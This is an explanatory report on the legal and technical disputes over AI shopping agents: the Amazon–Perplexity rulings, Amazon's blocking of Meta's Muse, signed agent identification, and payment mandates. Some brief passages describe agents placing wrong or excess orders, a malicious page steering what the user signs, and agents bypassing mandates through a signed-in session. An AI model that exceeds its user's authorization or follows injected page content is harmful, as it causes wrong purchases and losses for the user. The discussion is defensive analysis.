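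An earlier decision supported treating the user's permission and the platform's permission separately. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had agreed to it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. But the Ninth Circuit put Chesney's order on hold on 17 March 2026, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

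#### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as meaning a person. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they called Comet's assistant "a tool, not a person". That left the question of whether the user or Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon.

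Comet's assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

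The ruling does not mean that Amazon consented or had to consent. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort law, which covers claims for harm outside a contract. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

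The reasoning may not protect agents that run outside the user's computer. ChatGPT's Chrome extension works in the user's browser, much as Comet does, but OpenAI's cloud browser and dots contact websites from the provider's computers. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that agents are increasingly moving to remote machines. If a local agent and a remote one placed the same headphones order on the same user's instructions, only the remote agent's provider might face a claim under the anti-hacking law.

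#### The position in December 2026

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are best placed to do so (MLex, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the activities of Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

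*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The ruling means that these claims could succeed if Amazon proves its allegations, which it has yet to do. The August decision rested on evidence that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so it might not cover a version of Comet that worked differently.

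Websites have won contract claims after hacking claims failed. The Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

But the shopper is the one who accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon suspended some customers' accounts over Comet, then reversed course, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The article suggests that pursuing users may fit the law better, because a principal, the person an agent acts for, is generally responsible for what the agent does. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman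 asks whether Amazon could sue users if Perplexity escapes liability. He sees a danger in requiring people to check every site's rules before visiting, but recognizes that site owners need a way to keep out hostile traffic. Losing an account with years of orders in it could be a much bigger loss for a user than one wrong pair of headphones.

### How an agent could identify itself

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. On 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began showing Muse users a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated its Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026) first reported this in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and can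 use them without seeing them.

Websites traditionally use a public file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors what they may read, addressing each program by its user-agent string. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) counted 101 sets of rules in Amazon's file, 100 of which barred the named program from the whole site. The file didn't name Muse because Meta had published no user-agent string for it. Even a rule naming Muse could not have enforced a block, because programs follow robots.txt voluntarily and can send a false name.

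A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than an operator's name. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, the agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeping the private one secret and publishing the public one at a known web address. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign details such as the site's name and an expiry time. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor who copied the operator's name couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key.

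OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which ran in a remote browser, already signed its requests this way. Signing is harder to secure in an extension, because either the private key would have to be stored on the user's computer or the provider's server would have to sign each request.

A valid signature shows who operates the agent, but not that the user authorized the order or that the site agreed to take it. It also gives site owners a reliable way to refuse the agent, which is one reason agent makers might hesitate to adopt signatures. Amazon says its own tool for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. An agent that identified itself and accepted opt-outs on Amazon might be added to the 100 refusals in the site's robots.txt.

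### A signed instruction to buy

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signatures to record what the user agreed to buy. The user signs a digital document called a mandate, and anyone who later alters it invalidates the signature. For headphones that the agent is to buy while the user is away, the original design would work like this:

1. The agent turns the request into an Intent Mandate, for example "one pair of wireless headphones, no more than $100 including shipping, before Friday".
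2. The user reads it and signs it with a key on their phone or computer.
3. The agent looks for headphones and sends the mandate to a shop. The shop returns a signed basket stating the exact product and total.
4. The software compares the basket with the mandate. If the shop isn't sure that they match, it can ask the user to come back and confirm.
5. A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank then decides whether to approve the payment.

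If the user is present, they sign the final basket, called a Cart Mandate, which fixes the product and price. This is stronger evidence of authorisation than a signed intent because it leaves the agent nothing to choose.

Whether the mandate stops each of the three wrong orders depends on what the user wrote in it and on whether the shop describes its products accurately in a form software can check.

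| Wrong order | "Headphones, $100 in total, by Friday" | The same, plus "wireless, to my home address" |
|---|---|---|
| Wired pair, $97 | Goes through | Stopped |
| Pair with warranty, $107 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Pair sent to a stranger, $97 | Goes through | Stopped |

Neither mandate would stop the agent from buying an inferior wireless pair for $97 because the shop listed it first. The mandate also has to be limited to one purchase, or the agent could buy five pairs at $97 each without breaking the price limit. If the agent reads a malicious page before it drafts the mandate, the attacker may influence what the user signs.

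A signed mandate can count against the user too. With the looser wording in the table, the shop could show that the buyer of the wired pair had authorized such a purchase, while with the stricter wording, the buyer could show that the agent or the shop had ignored the instruction. The signature is evidence of what the user agreed to, but the protocol alone doesn't determine who refunds the $97.

### Card networks' schemes and what is in use

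Visa and Mastercard build their controls around the card and the agent rather than a description of the purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a registered agent, so a thief who copies the token can't use it like an ordinary card number. Visa's Intelligent Commerce also uses tokens and lets the cardholder set spending limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds signed web requests, similar to Web Bot Auth, so a shop can tell an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic. These measures make a stolen card number less useful and help a bank recognize an agent's payment, but a registered agent could still use a valid token to buy the wrong headphones.

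The schemes are no longer just proposals, but there is little public evidence of their use. Google launched its protocol with more than 60 partner companies as a specification with sample code, which shops and payment companies have to build into their systems. Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its US cardholders by the end of 2025. That December, Visa reported that its partners had completed hundreds of agent transactions, which is a tiny number for a card network, though it has probably grown since.

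A browser agent in a signed-in session can bypass all of this. If the shop has the user's ordinary card on file, the agent only has to click the order button, and the payment may look normal to the bank. A signed mandate therefore limits the agent only if it has no other way to pay. Some banks offer virtual cards with their own number and spending cap, a cruder limit that doesn't require the shop's cooperation. With a $100 cap and no other card saved in the account, the bank would decline the $107 order, but the wired headphones and the stranger's parcel would both go through.
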